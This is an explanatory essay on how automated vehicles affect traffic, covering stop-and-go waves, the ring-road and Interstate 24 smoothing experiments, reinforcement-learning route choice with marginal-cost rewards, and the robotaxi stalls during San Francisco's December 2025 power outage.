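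Waymo probably has the data for a better test, because its cars have driven the same San Francisco streets before and after the change, and their sensors can measure the gap each time someone turns or merges in front of them. If people had been learning to take advantage of the cars, those gaps should have shrunk in the years before 2025. The gaps should have grown again afterward if the new style discouraged this behavior, while the gaps people accept in front of human drivers on the same streets should have stayed about the same.

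## Stop-and-go waves: from the ring road to Interstate 24

Traffic can also break down when nobody has learned anything or taken advantage of anyone. On a crowded freeway, cars may slow to a crawl, speed up and slow down again without passing a crash, a merge or roadworks. This is called a stop-and-go wave, or phantom jam. It comes from the way drivers follow the car in front, so software that controls a car's speed can make a wave weaker or stronger.

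### How a jam forms without a bottleneck

Suppose a driver in dense traffic lifts off the accelerator for a moment. The driver behind notices only after the gap has shrunk, and has to slow down more to restore it. The next driver slows down even more, and so on, until a driver farther back has to stop.

The jam then persists because cars join the back while others leave the front one at a time, so it moves backward along the road. If each stopped car takes up 7.5 meters and each driver sets off 1.8 seconds after the one in front, the front of the jam moves back at 7.5/1.8 meters per second, or 15 km/h. *A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave Suppression Strategies* (He, Laval and colleagues, 2025) reports that real waves move at 10 to 20 km/h and often keep their shape for tens of kilometers. Cars may leave a wave at a rate up to 25 percent below the road's capacity, so the wave can also reduce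 how much traffic gets through.

The driver who started the jam never sees it. A stop-and-go wave needs only enough cars driving close together, though jams also form because too many people choose the same road.

### String stability

A car-following equation describes how a driver changes speed in response to the car ahead. One of the simplest is the optimal velocity model, which Piccoli (2023), in *Control of multi-agent systems*, reviews along with several others:

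*dv*/*dt* = *α* [*V*(*s*) − *v*]

Here *v* is the car's speed, *s* is the gap to the car in front, and *V*(*s*) is the speed the driver thinks is right for that gap. The driver accelerates when going slower than *V*(*s*) and brakes when going faster. *α* measures how quickly the driver corrects the speed, and 1/*α* is the driver's adjustment time in seconds.

A line of cars is string stable if a disturbance shrinks from each car to the next, and string unstable if it grows. In this model, small disturbances shrink when *α* is greater than 2*V*′(*s*), where *V*′(*s*) is the extra speed the driver wants for each extra meter of gap. If a driver wants to go 1 meter per second faster for every 1.4 meters of extra gap, small disturbances shrink only when the adjustment time is below 0.7 seconds. If the adjustment time is 1.2 seconds, a disturbance that repeats about every 13 seconds grows by 10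 percent at each car.

A driver like this causes no trouble alone. The car returns smoothly to the right speed after each disturbance, and nobody crashes. The problem appears only when many such drivers follow one another, though a two-car test can detect it by comparing how much each car slows down.

In the earlier example, each driver in a line of cars enlarges a dip in speed by 10 percent. If every tenth vehicle instead has software that passes on only 40 percent of the dip it receives, the nine human drivers multiply the dip by 1.1⁹, or about 2.36, and the tenth vehicle reduces it to 94 percent of its original size. After 100 cars, a dip of 1 km/h shrinks to about 0.56 km/h. If the tenth vehicle passes on 50 percent, each group of ten multiplies the dip by 1.18, and after 100 cars it grows to about 5.2 km/h.

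The task gets much harder when controlled vehicles are rare. If one vehicle in 25 is controlled, it must pass on no more than about a tenth of the dip. At one in 50, the limit falls below 1 percent, because the 49 drivers in between multiply the dip by more than 100. These figures exaggerate the growth of large waves, since a dip stops growing once cars come to a standstill.

### The ring-road experiments

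In 2008, Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues showed that human drivers can produce stop-and-go waves with no outside cause. They had about 20 people drive around a single-lane circle, each following the car in front. The waves appeared even though there were no lane changes or bottlenecks.

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the experiment in Arizona with 21 or 22 cars on a circle 260 meters around. They used one car to try to damp the wave. A person always steered it, but software could control its speed. The researchers told the other drivers to concentrate on catching up whenever a gap opened, so that they would not smooth the wave themselves.

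The special car tried to hold the average speed of the traffic. In a wave, the car ahead repeatedly speeds up and slows down, so the gap between the two cars opens and closes. The car holding the average speed still covers the same distance in the same time as the car ahead, and the driver behind it has a steady car to follow.

Stern and colleagues tried this in three ways. In run A, they gave the software a speed to hold unless the gap became too small. In run B, a trained driver did the same using the speedometer. In run C, the software calculated its target speed from the car's average speed over the previous 38 seconds, about one lap. The table compares the period when the wave first appeared with the best period of control in each run.

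| | Spread of speeds (standard deviation) | Fuel use | Heavy braking | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A: software with a given speed | −81% | −43% | −99% | +14% |
| Run B: trained driver | −50% | −22% | −76% | +10% |
| Run C: software with its own target | −55% | −28% | −74% | −3% |

The 43 percent fuel saving comes from 55 seconds of run A, when the special car held 7.5 meters per second. The researchers then raised the speed to 8 meters per second, which was faster than the traffic, so the car had to brake and the wave returned. When they lowered it to 7.5 again, the wave faded, but the fuel saving was only 32 percent. Even after they switched the control off, fuel use over the rest of the run was 29 percent lower than in the original wave. Part of the apparent saving may therefore reflect how severe the original wave was.

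Run B gives a cleaner comparison. Fuel use fell from 21.8 to 17.0 liters per 100 km while the trained driver smoothed the traffic, then rose to 21.6 when that driver resumed ordinary driving. The run also shows that a person can smooth traffic without automation, at least with help from an observer who works out the right speed.

Run C needed no such help, but the software did not fully restore smooth traffic. Cars used 20.9 liters per 100 km with the software on, compared with 29.0 in the wave and 17.7 before the wave appeared. A second wave formed while the software was on, but the software damped it too.

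### Why a closed ring flatters the result

On a ring, every wave comes back to the controlled car. Suppose 20 human drivers each enlarge a dip in speed by 10 percent and the controlled car passes on a tenth of it. The dip then shrinks by about a third with each trip around the ring, until it disappears. On an open road, the controlled car meets the wave only once, so the dip grows back to its full size after about 24 more human drivers.

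*Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) describes this as a difference in feedback. On an open road, a car that responds only to vehicles ahead affects the traffic behind it but gets no information back. On a ring, the cars behind the controlled car are also ahead of it, so its own driving eventually affects it.

The ring also has a fixed number of cars, which makes it easier to find the right speed to hold. On a freeway, the right speed changes as cars join and leave, and nobody knows it exactly. New cars keep arriving at the back of a jam. He and colleagues discuss a theoretical study in which a single car can absorb a wave by slowing early, but only if fewer cars arrive than the road can carry.

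The instruction to close gaps may have affected the size of the benefit too. It probably made the waves stronger than in ordinary driving, which left more fuel use and braking to reduce. But it may also have made the waves harder to remove, so the net effect is uncertain.

### Cruise control that makes waves worse

Adaptive cruise control is a driver-assistance system that holds a chosen speed on an open road and a chosen gap behind another car. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, note that commercial systems are designed mostly for safety and comfort rather than to improve traffic flow.

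These aims can conflict. A gentle system takes longer to adjust its speed, and in the optimal velocity model it then needs a longer gap to keep traffic stable. If the adjustment time is 1 second, the gap has to grow by more than 2 meters for each extra meter per second of speed. Real systems also respond to the speed of the car in front, which helps keep traffic stable, but delays in sensing and braking make this harder.

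Field tests have confirmed that commercial adaptive cruise control can amplify traffic waves. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, George Gunter and colleagues (2020) tested seven car models and found that none were string stable. This means a traffic wave can grow as it passes through a line of these cars, even when their cruise control is working as designed. Whether automation smooths traffic depends on how engineers tune it.

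### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

The largest attempt to smooth real traffic took place on Interstate 24 near Nashville from November 14 to 18, 2022. In Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022), the mathematician Benjamin Seibold, one of the project's leaders, says the vehicles "will not eliminate congestion" but will make rides steadier and save fuel.

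The fleet had 100 cars: 97 Nissan Rogues, with Toyota RAV4s and Cadillac XT5s making up the rest. The researchers call them automated vehicles, but human drivers steered them and remained responsible, so the project tested driver assistance. More than 150 hired drivers took turns driving loops during the morning rush, while 276 cameras tracked every vehicle on about four miles of freeway. The researchers split the fleet between two routes because a single loop could have caused a queue at an exit that spilled back onto the freeway.

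The control system's central computer estimated traffic speeds along the road and suggested a speed for each car. It used reports that the cars sent every second and commercial traffic data that were about three minutes old. A small computer in each car combined the suggested speed with data from the car's own sensors. In the Nissans and Cadillacs, it adjusted the speed setting of the existing cruise control. In the Toyotas, it could request a particular acceleration.

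Before the test, Lee and colleagues compared 12 versions of the in-car software for the Nissans and Cadillacs, each with two versions of the central planner. They chose a version trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions in simulation and learns which ones earn a higher score. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lee and Bayen, 2024) describes how the team designed the simulators and scoring rules and moved the trained software onto the road.

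### Gains in simulation

In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning and Real-World Trajectory Data*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) trained a related controller for I-24. In each simulation, the first car repeated a recorded drive on the freeway, and the controlled car and 24 simulated human drivers followed it. The controller lost points for sharp acceleration, large gaps and fuel use, including fuel used by the cars behind it, so it could improve its score by making their driving smoother.

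The researchers then tested the controller on six other recorded drives, with 200 cars following each one. The table shows the increase in miles per gallon for all the cars together on three of the drives.

| | 4% controlled, no lane changes | 4% controlled, lane changes | 10% controlled, no lane changes | 10% controlled, lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly free-flowing drive | +4.3% | +6.1% | +7.3% | +8.4% |
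| Drive 5 | +17.1% | +8.4% | +22.6% | +15.8% |
| Drive with the most stop-and-go traffic | +20.0% | +15.4% | +29.0% | +18.6% |

When 4 percent of cars were controlled, lane changes halved the gain on drive 5. Averaged over all six drives, the gain fell only from about 11 to 9 percent, because lane changes increased it on two drives. The 15.4 percent rise in miles per gallon means cars used about 13 percent less fuel per mile, but 5 percent fewer cars got through in that case.

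These gains depend on how the simulated drivers behave. Lichtlé and colleagues chose settings that made waves grow at speeds below 18 meters per second, which gave the controller waves to remove. Cars could cut in or leave at rates based on I-24 data, but the simulation had only one lane, so it could not show the effects on traffic in other lanes.

### What the cameras measured

Drivers had the controllers switched on 38 percent of the time on November 16 and 78 percent on November 17. Lee and colleagues attribute the increase to drivers becoming more comfortable with the system and to more reliable communication. They did not expect so few cars to remove every wave, and waves remained in the camera data.

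Their evidence of a benefit consists mainly of examples. On November 16, one wave weakened as it passed two active cars, grew as it passed four inactive ones, and weakened again as it reached several other active cars. Later that morning, traffic burned unusually large amounts of fuel in an area where all the controllers were off. The next day had no similar groups of inactive cars and no similarly large areas of high fuel use.

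However, heavy traffic could itself have caused the controllers to switch off. In the Toyota used for a separate analysis, the driver could switch the controller on only above 20 mph, and strong braking by the car ahead could turn it off. If the other cars had similar limits, their controllers would tend to be off in the worst traffic, even if active controllers had no effect on traffic. Switching the whole fleet on and off at random times would have avoided this problem.

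The most precise measurement comes from that separate analysis, *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023), which followed a single Toyota through one wave on November 16. The Toyota's software used explicit rules, not reinforcement learning. The researchers compared how much car speeds varied behind the Toyota with how much they varied up to 1,400 meters ahead of it. Each row in the table covers all the cars from the Toyota back to the distance shown.

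| Distance behind the Toyota | Difference in speed variance |
|---|---|
| 200 meters | −58% |
| 400 meters | −52% |
| 600 meters | −52% |
| 800 meters | −41% |
| 1,000 meters | −22% |
| 1,200 meters | −11% |
| 1,400 meters | +5% |

Traffic was much steadier close behind the Toyota, but waves began to reappear about 600 meters behind it. We would expect this from string instability, because the human drivers following the controlled car can amplify any disturbance it leaves.

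The effect was also weaker than on the ring. Hayat and colleagues reported a 52 percent reduction in variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, so the standard deviation fell by only about 31 percent. Stern and colleagues reported reductions in standard deviation of 50 to 81 percent in the three ring-road runs.

Hayat and colleagues also saw the wave continue in a lane without a controlled car, which makes it more likely that the Toyota caused the improvement. But they measured one car in one wave, and waves can change for other reasons as they move. Repeating the measurement for many waves, including some that passed the same car with its controller off, would show how much of the difference the software caused.

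The 600-meter range gives a rough idea of how many controlled cars a road might need. If cars are 25 meters apart, 600 meters contains 24 of them, so about one car in 25 in each lane, or 4 percent, would need an active controller for the smooth stretches to meet. Hayat and colleagues expected only 1 to 3 percent of the traffic to be controlled cars, and many of those had their controllers off.

*Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a post by Berkeley researchers, later gave energy savings of 15 to 20 percent. This figure applies only to traffic around the controlled cars, and most of the freeway was not close behind an active car. It also relies on a model of fuel use, because cameras record only how vehicles move. The model is probably not the main weakness, since Lee and colleagues report that their fuel models came within 4 percent of a more detailed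 simulator on flat roads. It is harder to know how much fuel the same traffic would have used without the controllers.

### Cut-ins and new waves

A controlled car needs space in front to absorb a wave, and on a freeway other drivers can take that space. Suppose the controlled car is traveling at 10 meters per second, 40 meters behind another car that slows to 5 meters per second for six seconds. The gap shrinks to 10 meters, and the controlled car never has to brake. But if a 5-meter-long car moves into the middle of the gap and also slows to 5 meters per second, the controlled car has only 17.5 meters left. It would hit the new car after 3.5 seconds if it kept its speed, so it has to brake and pass some of the wave on to the traffic behind.

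A close cut-in could also switch off the controller in the Toyota. The driver then had to restore a suitable gap manually before turning the controller back on. But lane changes aren't always harmful. Stern and colleagues point out that a car leaving a lane creates a gap, which can help to damp a wave.

Engineers can discourage cut-ins by limiting the gap an automated car leaves ahead of it, but a smaller gap absorbs less of the variation in traffic speed. Lichtlé and colleagues made their car accelerate if it fell more than 120 meters behind the car ahead, or more than six seconds behind at higher speeds. In their simulations, raising the limit usually saved more fuel but reduced the flow of traffic.

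Slowing traffic to remove one wave can create another. In a test on the Dutch A12 freeway, published in 2010 and described by He and colleagues, operators temporarily lowered the speed limit to stop waves. This worked in some cases, but in others the lower limit set off new waves behind the original one. A controlled car that slows down to open a gap could do the same.

The Nashville test also gave other drivers little chance to adapt, because it lasted five days and most of the controlled cars were ordinary Nissan Rogues. If such cars became common and easy to recognize, drivers could learn that the cars leave useful gaps, and the cars might then smooth traffic less than they did in the test.

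## Daily route choice when some vehicles learn together

Stop-and-go waves come from how drivers follow one another, but roads also jam when too many people choose the same route. Commuters choose a route every morning and learn from how long earlier trips took. Automated vehicles could learn in much the same way. In some simulations of many automated vehicles learning at once, the vehicles never find the best route, or they find it but leave other drivers worse off.

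### Two roads and 1,000 drivers

In a congestion game, people choose among shared resources, such as roads, that get slower as more people use them. *URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) treats commuting as a repeated congestion game, because the same drivers face the same choice each day.

Suppose 1,000 drivers can choose between a highway that always takes 30 minutes and a shortcut that takes 10 + *n*/50 minutes when *n* drivers use it. If everyone uses the shortcut, it takes 10 + 1,000/50 = 30 minutes. This is a user equilibrium, because no driver can arrive sooner by changing route alone.

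If the drivers split evenly, the 500 on the shortcut need 20 minutes and the 500 on the highway still need 30, for an average of 25. This split has the lowest possible average, so it is the system optimum. Nobody is worse off than before, but the split isn't stable, because any driver on the highway could switch to the shortcut and save almost ten minutes.

Drivers overuse the shortcut because they ignore the delay they cause. Each extra car adds only 1/50 of a minute, or 1.2 seconds, to everyone else's trip, but with 1,000 cars on the shortcut that comes to about 20 minutes. This total delay to others is the car's marginal cost. When cars split evenly between the two routes, it is about 10 minutes. Adding the driver's own 20 minutes gives 30, the same as on the highway, so moving one more car either way would not reduce total travel time.

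The drivers could take turns using the highway, and each would average 25 minutes. Unlike in the game of chicken, though, a driver benefits from breaking the pattern. A driver who skips a turn on the highway saves almost ten minutes and delays the others by 1.2 seconds each, which nobody would notice.

### Ten vehicles learning at once

*Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) simulates 22 drivers who make the same trip every day and can take either a short road that ends at a yield sign or a longer road that has priority.

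There are two user equilibria. If everyone takes the short road, nobody has to yield, and the average trip lasts 53.1 seconds. If everyone takes the long road, the average is 65.9 seconds, but a driver who tries the short road alone has to wait for all the others to pass. The paper in one place calls the long-road equilibrium optimal, but its table and figures show that the short-road equilibrium is better.

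The researchers first replaced one human driver with a vehicle that chose its route by reinforcement learning, and every algorithm they tried found the best route. When they then replaced ten drivers, only two of seven algorithms, MAPPO and IPPO, learned to choose well. The table shows the average trip time in seconds for all 22 drivers after training, starting from the better equilibrium.

| | Humans keep their routes | Humans sometimes switch |
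|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 54.0 | 72.3 |
| IPPO | 57.4 | 70.1 |
| Five other algorithms | 67.0 to 71.8 | 65.6 to 72.2 |

With the five other algorithms, the vehicles' choices stayed close to random. When the humans kept their routes, travel was slower than if everyone had taken the long road. That makes sense, because when vehicles are spread over both roads, those on the short one have to keep yielding.

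Even the successful algorithms needed long training. MAPPO and IPPO settled on the short road after about 6,000 episodes. Each episode is one day of commuting, so this took about 16 years. A figure caption in the paper equates 8,000 training episodes with "over 20 days", but they amount to almost 22 years.

One set of numbers in the paper's table can't be right. The table lists an average of 39.5 seconds for a centralized version of IPPO that started from the worse equilibrium, far below the 53.1 seconds that is supposed to be the best possible. All three numbers in this set are about 60 percent of the corresponding ones for centralized MAPPO, which could happen if, for example, the researchers added up three completed runs and divided by five. The error doesn't affect the comparison above.

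### Why learning together is harder

A learning problem is non-stationary if it changes while the learner is working on it. A single learning vehicle among 21 drivers with fixed habits faces a stationary problem. It tries both roads, compares the travel times and keeps using the faster road.

When ten vehicles learn together, each one's travel time depends on which roads the other nine try that day. Suppose each vehicle experiments with the long road one day in ten. The other nine then all take the short road on only 0.9⁹, or 39 percent, of days. On the other days, a vehicle on the short road may have to yield to an experimenting one and wrongly learn that the short road is slow. If it then moves to the long road, it slows the vehicles still on the short road, and they learn the same false lesson.

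Psarou and colleagues saw failures begin with only three to five learning vehicles. But more learners are not always worse. In *Agent-Based Evolutionary Dynamics for Mixed Autonomy Weaving Ramps*, a 2026 simulation of ramps where entering and leaving traffic cross, small fleets had to learn slowly, while larger ones could adapt faster without lasting oscillations.

People who change their routes also make the environment non-stationary. When Psarou and colleagues gave human drivers a 10 percent chance of switching roads, the automated vehicles trained with MAPPO or IPPO moved to the long road. Their trips then averaged about 65 seconds, while the humans' trips averaged 74 seconds with IPPO and 78 with MAPPO, probably because many humans were still on the short road and had to yield.

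The simulated people switched roads at random, not in response to anything they had experienced, although the researchers call this "adaptation". If ten people each have a 10 percent chance of taking the long road on a given day, at least one of them does so on 65 percent of days, and everyone on the short road may have to wait. The paper also does not compare its results with those for 22 human drivers who switch at random, so some of the extra delay might have occurred without automated vehicles.

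The years of training would be a problem for other drivers only if the vehicles trained on real streets. Psarou and colleagues argue that this may be necessary because simulated drivers are not realistic enough. A company could still do most of the training in simulation, where 22 years of commuting would take only computing time, but what the vehicles learn may then be less reliable on real streets.

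Learning algorithms can also perform poorly on larger networks. Akman and colleagues built a benchmark from 29 real road networks and tested four learning algorithms on three of them. Despite long training, the algorithms rarely did better than the simulated human drivers.

### Counting the delay to others

One remedy is to include a vehicle's marginal cost in its reward, the score it learns to increase. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima* (Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the 22-driver network. With some algorithms, the ten vehicles came close to the best choice after only about 100 simulated days.

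That was an easy case, because each vehicle's best route was also best for everyone, and the 12 human drivers never changed their routes. The researchers also tried ten automated vehicles among 111 drivers on the road network of Saint-Arnoult, a French town. Counting the delay to all drivers reduced total travel time by five seconds out of 27,494, which is too little to mean much.

The most informative test came in October 2026. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, simulated 1,035 drivers in the German city of Ingolstadt and 523 in Provins, France. Each driver had four possible routes. After 300 days, the researchers replaced some of the drivers with automated vehicles, which trained for 10,000 simulated days. The reward for vehicle *i* was:

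*rᵢ* = −*eᵢ* − *β mᵢ*, with *mᵢ* = Σ (*eⱼ* − *eⱼ*′), summed over every other vehicle *j*

Here *eᵢ* is the vehicle's own travel time and *mᵢ* is its marginal cost. To find *mᵢ*, the researchers reran the same day without vehicle *i*. Each *eⱼ*′ is another vehicle's travel time in that second run. The weight *β* sets how much the delay to others counts, and a selfish vehicle has *β* = 0.

The table shows how travel times in Ingolstadt changed when 40 percent of vehicles became automated, compared with the days before.

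| | Human drivers | Automated vehicles | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (*β* = 0) | +1.7% | −3.7% | −0.5% |
| *β* = 0.1 | +1.1% | −3.8% | −0.9% |
| *β* = 0.2 | about +1.0% | about −2.5% | about −0.4% |

Selfish routing added about ten seconds to a human driver's ten-minute trip, although average travel time fell. With *β* = 0.1, the increase was about six seconds, and the automated vehicles' trips did not get longer.

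Some of the automated vehicles' advantage may come from current traffic information rather than learning. Before choosing a route, each automated vehicle received an estimate of current travel times based on vehicles that had left earlier, while the simulated humans relied on memory. Many real drivers get similar information from a navigation app, so the advantage over them might be smaller.

### Why more weight made traffic worse

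Surprisingly, everyone together did worse at *β* = 0.2 than at 0.1. In the two-road example, drivers who gave the delay they cause others a weight of 0.1 would settle with about 909 cars on the shortcut, which would then take 28.2 minutes. At a weight of 1, they would split evenly between the two roads, which is the system optimum.

The same reasoning applies to any network. With *β* = 1, a vehicle's reward is the total travel time the other vehicles would have without it, minus the total travel time of all vehicles. The vehicle's choice can't affect the first total, so it gets the best reward by choosing the route that minimizes the second. Yet in Provins, *β* = 1 made the whole system slower than smaller values did.

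The vehicles probably had trouble learning. Removing one car from a detailed simulation can slightly change hundreds of other trips, so the marginal cost may vary a lot from day to day. A higher weight makes the reward noisier. The vehicles could also get stuck in a combination of routes that no single vehicle can improve, even though several could do so by moving together. Longer training at *β* = 1 would help distinguish these explanations, because more practice should reduce the effect of noise but might not free vehicles that are stuck.

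The method also requires many extra simulations, 4.14 million for about 414 automated vehicles over 10,000 days. Psarou and colleagues reduced the number by counting the delay to others only for the vehicles whose choices seemed to matter most. When they did this for the top 10 percent of automated vehicles, those vehicles' trips became 0.2 percent longer and the selfish vehicles' trips became 4.2 percent shorter.

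The most influential vehicles may have had less to gain in the first place, so that gap may overstate how much they lost by being considerate. When the researchers picked 10 percent of the vehicles at random instead, the considerate vehicles saved 3.5 percent and the selfish ones 3.8 percent, a difference well within the variation between runs.

### Human drivers who keep learning

In the Ingolstadt and Provins simulations, human drivers stopped learning after day 300 and chose among the four routes with fixed probabilities from then on. They kept using a street as often as before even if automated vehicles crowded it. Real drivers would probably try other streets, which could reduce their own delay or move it to someone else. The 1.7 percent increase is therefore an estimate of the effect before people adapt.

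In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) did let people adapt. They simulated 1,200 drivers in the Hungarian town of Csömör and replaced 377 of them with automated vehicles. The human drivers stopped learning while the vehicles trained, then resumed for another 2,000 days. At the end, selfish vehicles had trips 4.6 percent shorter than before, and human drivers had trips 0.7 percent longer. Human drivers were still worse off after adapting, at least on this network.

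When the researchers in the Csömör simulations rewarded each vehicle only for reducing everyone's average travel time, the average rose by 7 percent and the automated vehicles' own trips became 23 percent longer. A single vehicle affects the average so little that the reward barely reflects whether its choice helped. Marginal cost is meant to solve this problem by isolating the delay that one vehicle causes.

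A fleet that plans its routes centrally avoids much of the difficulty of learning together, and it can help other drivers even when it serves only itself. In the two-road example, suppose one company controls 500 of the 1,000 cars and wants the lowest average time for its fleet, while everyone else stays on the shortcut. The company does best by sending 250 cars to the highway. The shortcut then takes 25 minutes, and the fleet averages 27.5. Compared with 30 minutes, both groups save time on average, but the other drivers save more. If each of the company's cars minimized its own time instead, they would all go back to the shortcut.

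Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers*, found a similar pattern in simulations of 1,000 drivers who kept learning from experience. Large selfish fleets made trips shorter for everyone, and human drivers gained more than the fleet did. But small selfish fleets gained at human drivers' expense, probably because the simulated people chose imperfectly and left one road faster than the other. A small fleet could put all its cars on the faster road and slow down the people already there.

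A company may also choose routes to gain customers rather than to shorten trips. *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling, 2025) describes a fleet that does this by making traffic unpredictable. In its example, two identical roads each have a travel time of 1 plus the share of traffic on that road. An even split would give everyone a travel time of 1.5. Instead, the fleet picks one road at random each day and sends 90 percent of the cars there, so that road takes 1.9 and the other takes 1.1.

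An independent driver doesn't know which road will be crowded, so their expected travel time is 1.5. The fleet can send the 10 percent of people who dislike automated cars down the clear road every day. A minute in an automated car feels like 1.3 minutes to them, so their trip feels like 1.3 × 1.1 = 1.43. That is less than 1.5, so they join. The other 90 percent like automated cars, and a minute in one feels like 0.7 minutes to them. They accept the crowded road because their trip feels like 0.7 × 1.9 = 1.33. Everyone prefers the fleet to driving independently, but the average trip takes 1.82, about 21 percent longer than with an even split.

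This strategy depends on keeping independent drivers uninformed. A navigation app that showed which road was crowded that morning would let them take the clear one, and the fleet would lose much of its advantage.

### Selfish vehicles that help everyone

Chen, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained automated vehicles to choose lanes on a simulated three-lane ring road, 1,000 meters around. Each vehicle's reward rose with its own speed and fell when it changed lanes. The reward did not include other vehicles' speeds.

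The automated vehicles changed lanes less often and gradually grouped in the middle and left lanes, while more human-driven cars moved to the right. The road's maximum flow rose by 90 to 130 vehicles per hour per lane, depending on the share of automated vehicles. Chen and colleagues call this collective rationality, meaning that vehicles pursuing their own interests end up cooperating.

Both human-driven and automated vehicles were supposed to be at least as fast as they were without the learned lane choices, but the test for this joint benefit was lenient and allowed average speeds to be up to 4 percent lower. Human drivers needed an allowance of only 1 percent, so the self-interested automated vehicles must have lost speed in at least one of the 12 traffic conditions.

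The main reason for the different result is probably the distance between vehicles. Chen and colleagues assumed that an automated vehicle stays 1 second behind another automated vehicle and 1.25 seconds behind a human driver, while human drivers stay 1.5 seconds behind everyone. At 15 meters per second, a 5-meter car with a 1.5-second gap takes up 27.5 meters of road, and one with a 1-second gap takes up 20. Automated vehicles that drive together free up space that everyone can use. In the route-choice simulations, automated vehicles take up as much road as any other car, so they can improve traffic only by using different roads.

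The learning problem was also easier because all the automated vehicles shared one neural network, as if they belonged to the same company, and so pooled their experience. In the 22-driver simulation, many of the algorithms trained a separate policy for each vehicle. The penalty for changing lanes may also have helped, because a lane change often makes other drivers brake. The penalty discourages this common way of delaying others, much as a marginal-cost reward does, even though Chen and colleagues describe the vehicles as self-interested.

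The human drivers on the ring followed fixed rules. They changed lanes in response to the cars around them but never learned that automated vehicles tend to gather on the left. Retraining the automated vehicles with equal following distances, and then without the lane-change penalty, would show how much of the benefit came from each assumption.

### Do real fleets learn their routes this way?

There is no public evidence that the vehicles in any deployed fleet learn to choose routes together. *RouteRL* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) describes the simulator used in most of these route-choice studies, and says that the routing strategies automated vehicles will adopt are still unknown. It mentions Tesla and Waymo only as companies that will need a routing algorithm.

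Robotaxis also differ from the simulated commuters. A robotaxi carries different people to different places all day, so it doesn't repeat one trip with a few fixed routes. Its company can send current traffic data to every car instead of letting each learn from its own delays. Even in San Francisco, Waymo's cars make up far less than 40 percent of traffic.

A fleet can crowd a street without learning if the same software gives many cars the same route. The empty Waymos that gathered in Atlanta are an example of such crowding, but they aren't evidence that the cars had learned the route together.

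Empty cars would be good for testing marginal-cost routing, since they have no passengers to delay. Waymo can't rerun a real morning with one car removed to measure the delay that car causes, but it could use a traffic model to estimate which streets are close to capacity and send empty cars elsewhere. The main drawbacks would be extra driving and sometimes a longer wait for the next passenger.

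## Robotaxi fleets that block the road: San Francisco, Wuhan and Atlanta

In San Francisco in December 2025, Wuhan in March 2026 and Atlanta in May 2026, many robotaxis from one company stopped or gathered in the same places at about the same time.

This can happen in two ways. In a shared fault, the cars have the same defect or depend on the same failed service, so each would have failed even if it were the only robotaxi in the city. In an outcome of interaction, each car would have managed on its own, but the cars cause problems by affecting one another, the staff who help them or the traffic around them.

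### The San Francisco power outage

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Sometimes, though, a car requests confirmation from remote assistance staff that it is safe to go, and waits until they answer.

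The table combines what Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission with the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo blocking traffic and have to move it |
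| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff call Waymo about a car that is blocking an ambulance |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls about a Waymo blocking the way to another fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
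| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about robotaxis |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, totaling at least 53 hours. Many cars must have stopped more than once, but several later reports counted the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In more than 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it.

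### How the queue grew

To see how such a backlog builds up, suppose cars send ten requests a minute and the staff can answer eight. The backlog grows by two a minute, so 120 cars are waiting after an hour. The last of them will wait 15 minutes, the time the staff need to answer 120 requests.

At seven requests a minute, the same staff would keep up and few cars would wait long. A modest rise in requests can therefore make a service that works well get worse every minute. This may be why Waymo noticed little trouble for the first five hours. It has not explained why requests jumped at about 5 p.m. The sun set around then, and unlit streets may have lowered the software's confidence. More cars may also have been out because it was the last Saturday before Christmas.

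A backlog also continues after its cause has ended. If requests fall to four a minute after the first hour, the staff need another 30 minutes to clear the 120 waiting cars. Suspending the service doesn't stop requests immediately, because cars still have to reach a depot or a parking place, possibly past more dark signals. That fits the city's records, in which reports peaked after Waymo had stopped taking passengers.

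The waiting cars also got in each other's way. Fortune reports that one resident saw five Waymos crowding the intersection outside his apartment. City records obtained by Fast Company describe six Waymos blocking an intersection at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocking a road at Alamo Square, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*.

Smith, who used the outage to argue for a stricter definition of the minimal risk condition, also speculated that companies' poor handling of requests for help could make delays grow well beyond what a staff shortage would cause. He has seen inadequate systems for sorting and assigning such requests elsewhere in the industry.

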